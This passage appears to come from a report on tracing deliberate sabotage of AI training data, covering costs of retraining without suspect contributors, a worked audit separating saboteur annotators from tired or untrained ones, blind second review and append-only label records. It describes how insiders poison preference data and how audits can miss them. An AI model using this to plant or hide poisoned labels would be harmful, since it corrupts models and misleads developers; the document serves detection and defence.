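An investigator also has to establish that the developer trained on the suspect data. The developer can check its own records, but a vendor or an outsider may have to infer this from the model. *WildTrace* (2026) tested methods for doing so on models fine-tuned on 10,000 to one million examples, and every method generally performed worse as the training set grew.

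### Retraining without one person's data

The most direct test is to train the model again without the suspect's work and see whether the fault disappears. Feldman and Zhang's measure of influence is based on the same comparison, but for one training example instead of everything one person contributed.

Fine-tuning the model again without each contributor's data in turn would be too expensive if there were many contributors. At $10,000 per run, testing 5,000 contributors would cost $50 million. If a single person caused the fault, the developer could instead leave out the data from half the contributors, see whether the fault disappeared, and keep halving the group of suspects. That would take 13 rounds and cost $650,000, with five runs per round to allow for chance differences between runs. But leaving out half the contributors also removes many honest examples of the rare case, which could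 cause a similar fault. If only ten specialists had worked on the topic, testing each of them separately would be simpler and cheaper.

No developer is likely to repeat a full pre-training run to test a suspicion about one person. Even the small models in *Deep Ignorance* were expensive to train, and leading models are far larger.

Replacing the suspect's labels with ones from a trusted expert makes a better comparison than deleting them, because deletion also removes the suspect's good work, and that alone might make the model worse. Deletion can't show the effect of omitted examples, since they stay missing. The developer would have to add them and see whether the model improved.

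### Evidence of intent

Even a perfect trace shows only whose data caused the fault, not whether that person intended it. An audit can narrow down the innocent explanations by comparing the person's errors with the skill they have shown in other work.

Suppose five of the 5,000 annotators are saboteurs who mislabel every edge case. Another 250 are honest but lack training and mislabel half of the edge cases, and the other 4,745 mislabel 20%. The developer looks for people who made at least eight errors in the audit but had earlier labelled at least nine out of ten similar cases correctly on another project.

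| Group | People | Expected to fail the audit | Expected to fail after doing well earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Honest but untrained | 250 | 14 | 0.15 |
| Other honest annotators | 4,745 | 0.4 | 0.14 |

The audit alone flags about 19 people, most of them innocent. Checking their earlier records as well narrows this to about five, nearly all of them saboteurs. But this assumes that every saboteur had previously done honest work on similar cases, and nobody knows how many saboteurs a real workforce contains. If there were none, anyone flagged by both checks would be innocent.

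A skilled person can also start making errors for ordinary reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the causes of inconsistent ratings and describes *annotator drift*, in which a person's labels change over time. It recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. New guidelines could also change a person's labels, so investigators should check whether colleagues' answers changed at the same time.

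The timing of errors can help distinguish these explanations. Tired people tend to do worse late in a shift and on many kinds of task. Errors that began the day after a pay dispute and affected only one topic would be harder to attribute to fatigue. But a dispute can also make an honest person careless, and an investigator who checks enough dates will usually find one that seems to fit.

Messages, notes and saved files are stronger evidence because they can show what the person meant to do. It would be hard to defend an annotator who, before the labels changed, wrote to a colleague about marking the dangerous answer as better. The scripts that former colleagues say they found in the ByteDance case would be evidence of this kind. Investigators also need to rule out the possibility that someone else used the account or altered the labels later.

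### Second review and records of changes

Sending every edge case to a second reviewer would add little work when edge cases are rare. In the example with 2,000 items, it would add ten labels, or 0.5%. If the first annotator deliberately mislabeled all ten, an honest reviewer who is right 80% of the time would disagree on about eight of them, and a third person could resolve the disagreements.

The reviewer should label each item without seeing the first answer, since Wu's participants rarely noticed when a recorded choice wasn't their own. To catch omissions, the reviewer needs the list of expected cases as well as the finished data.

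Reviews are more useful if the developer can find out later who did what. A good record would include each original label, who gave it and when, every later change, and the version of the guidelines in force at the time. It should allow new entries but no deletions, so that an insider with access to the stored ratings couldn't quietly reverse them. It should also cover the decisions of the engineers who set filters and the managers who write guidelines.

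Many public preference data sets don't identify their annotators. Huang and colleagues had no annotator identities for HelpSteer2, one of their two data sets, so they used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in. A code in place of a name would be enough to compare one person's work across batches while protecting their privacy, but vendors and subcontractors would have to pass it on with the data.

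Hershkovitz recommends that government agencies require such controls when people create a data set, not only when a model goes into use. The records would also have to be kept after the people in them leave their jobs, which they often hold only briefly.
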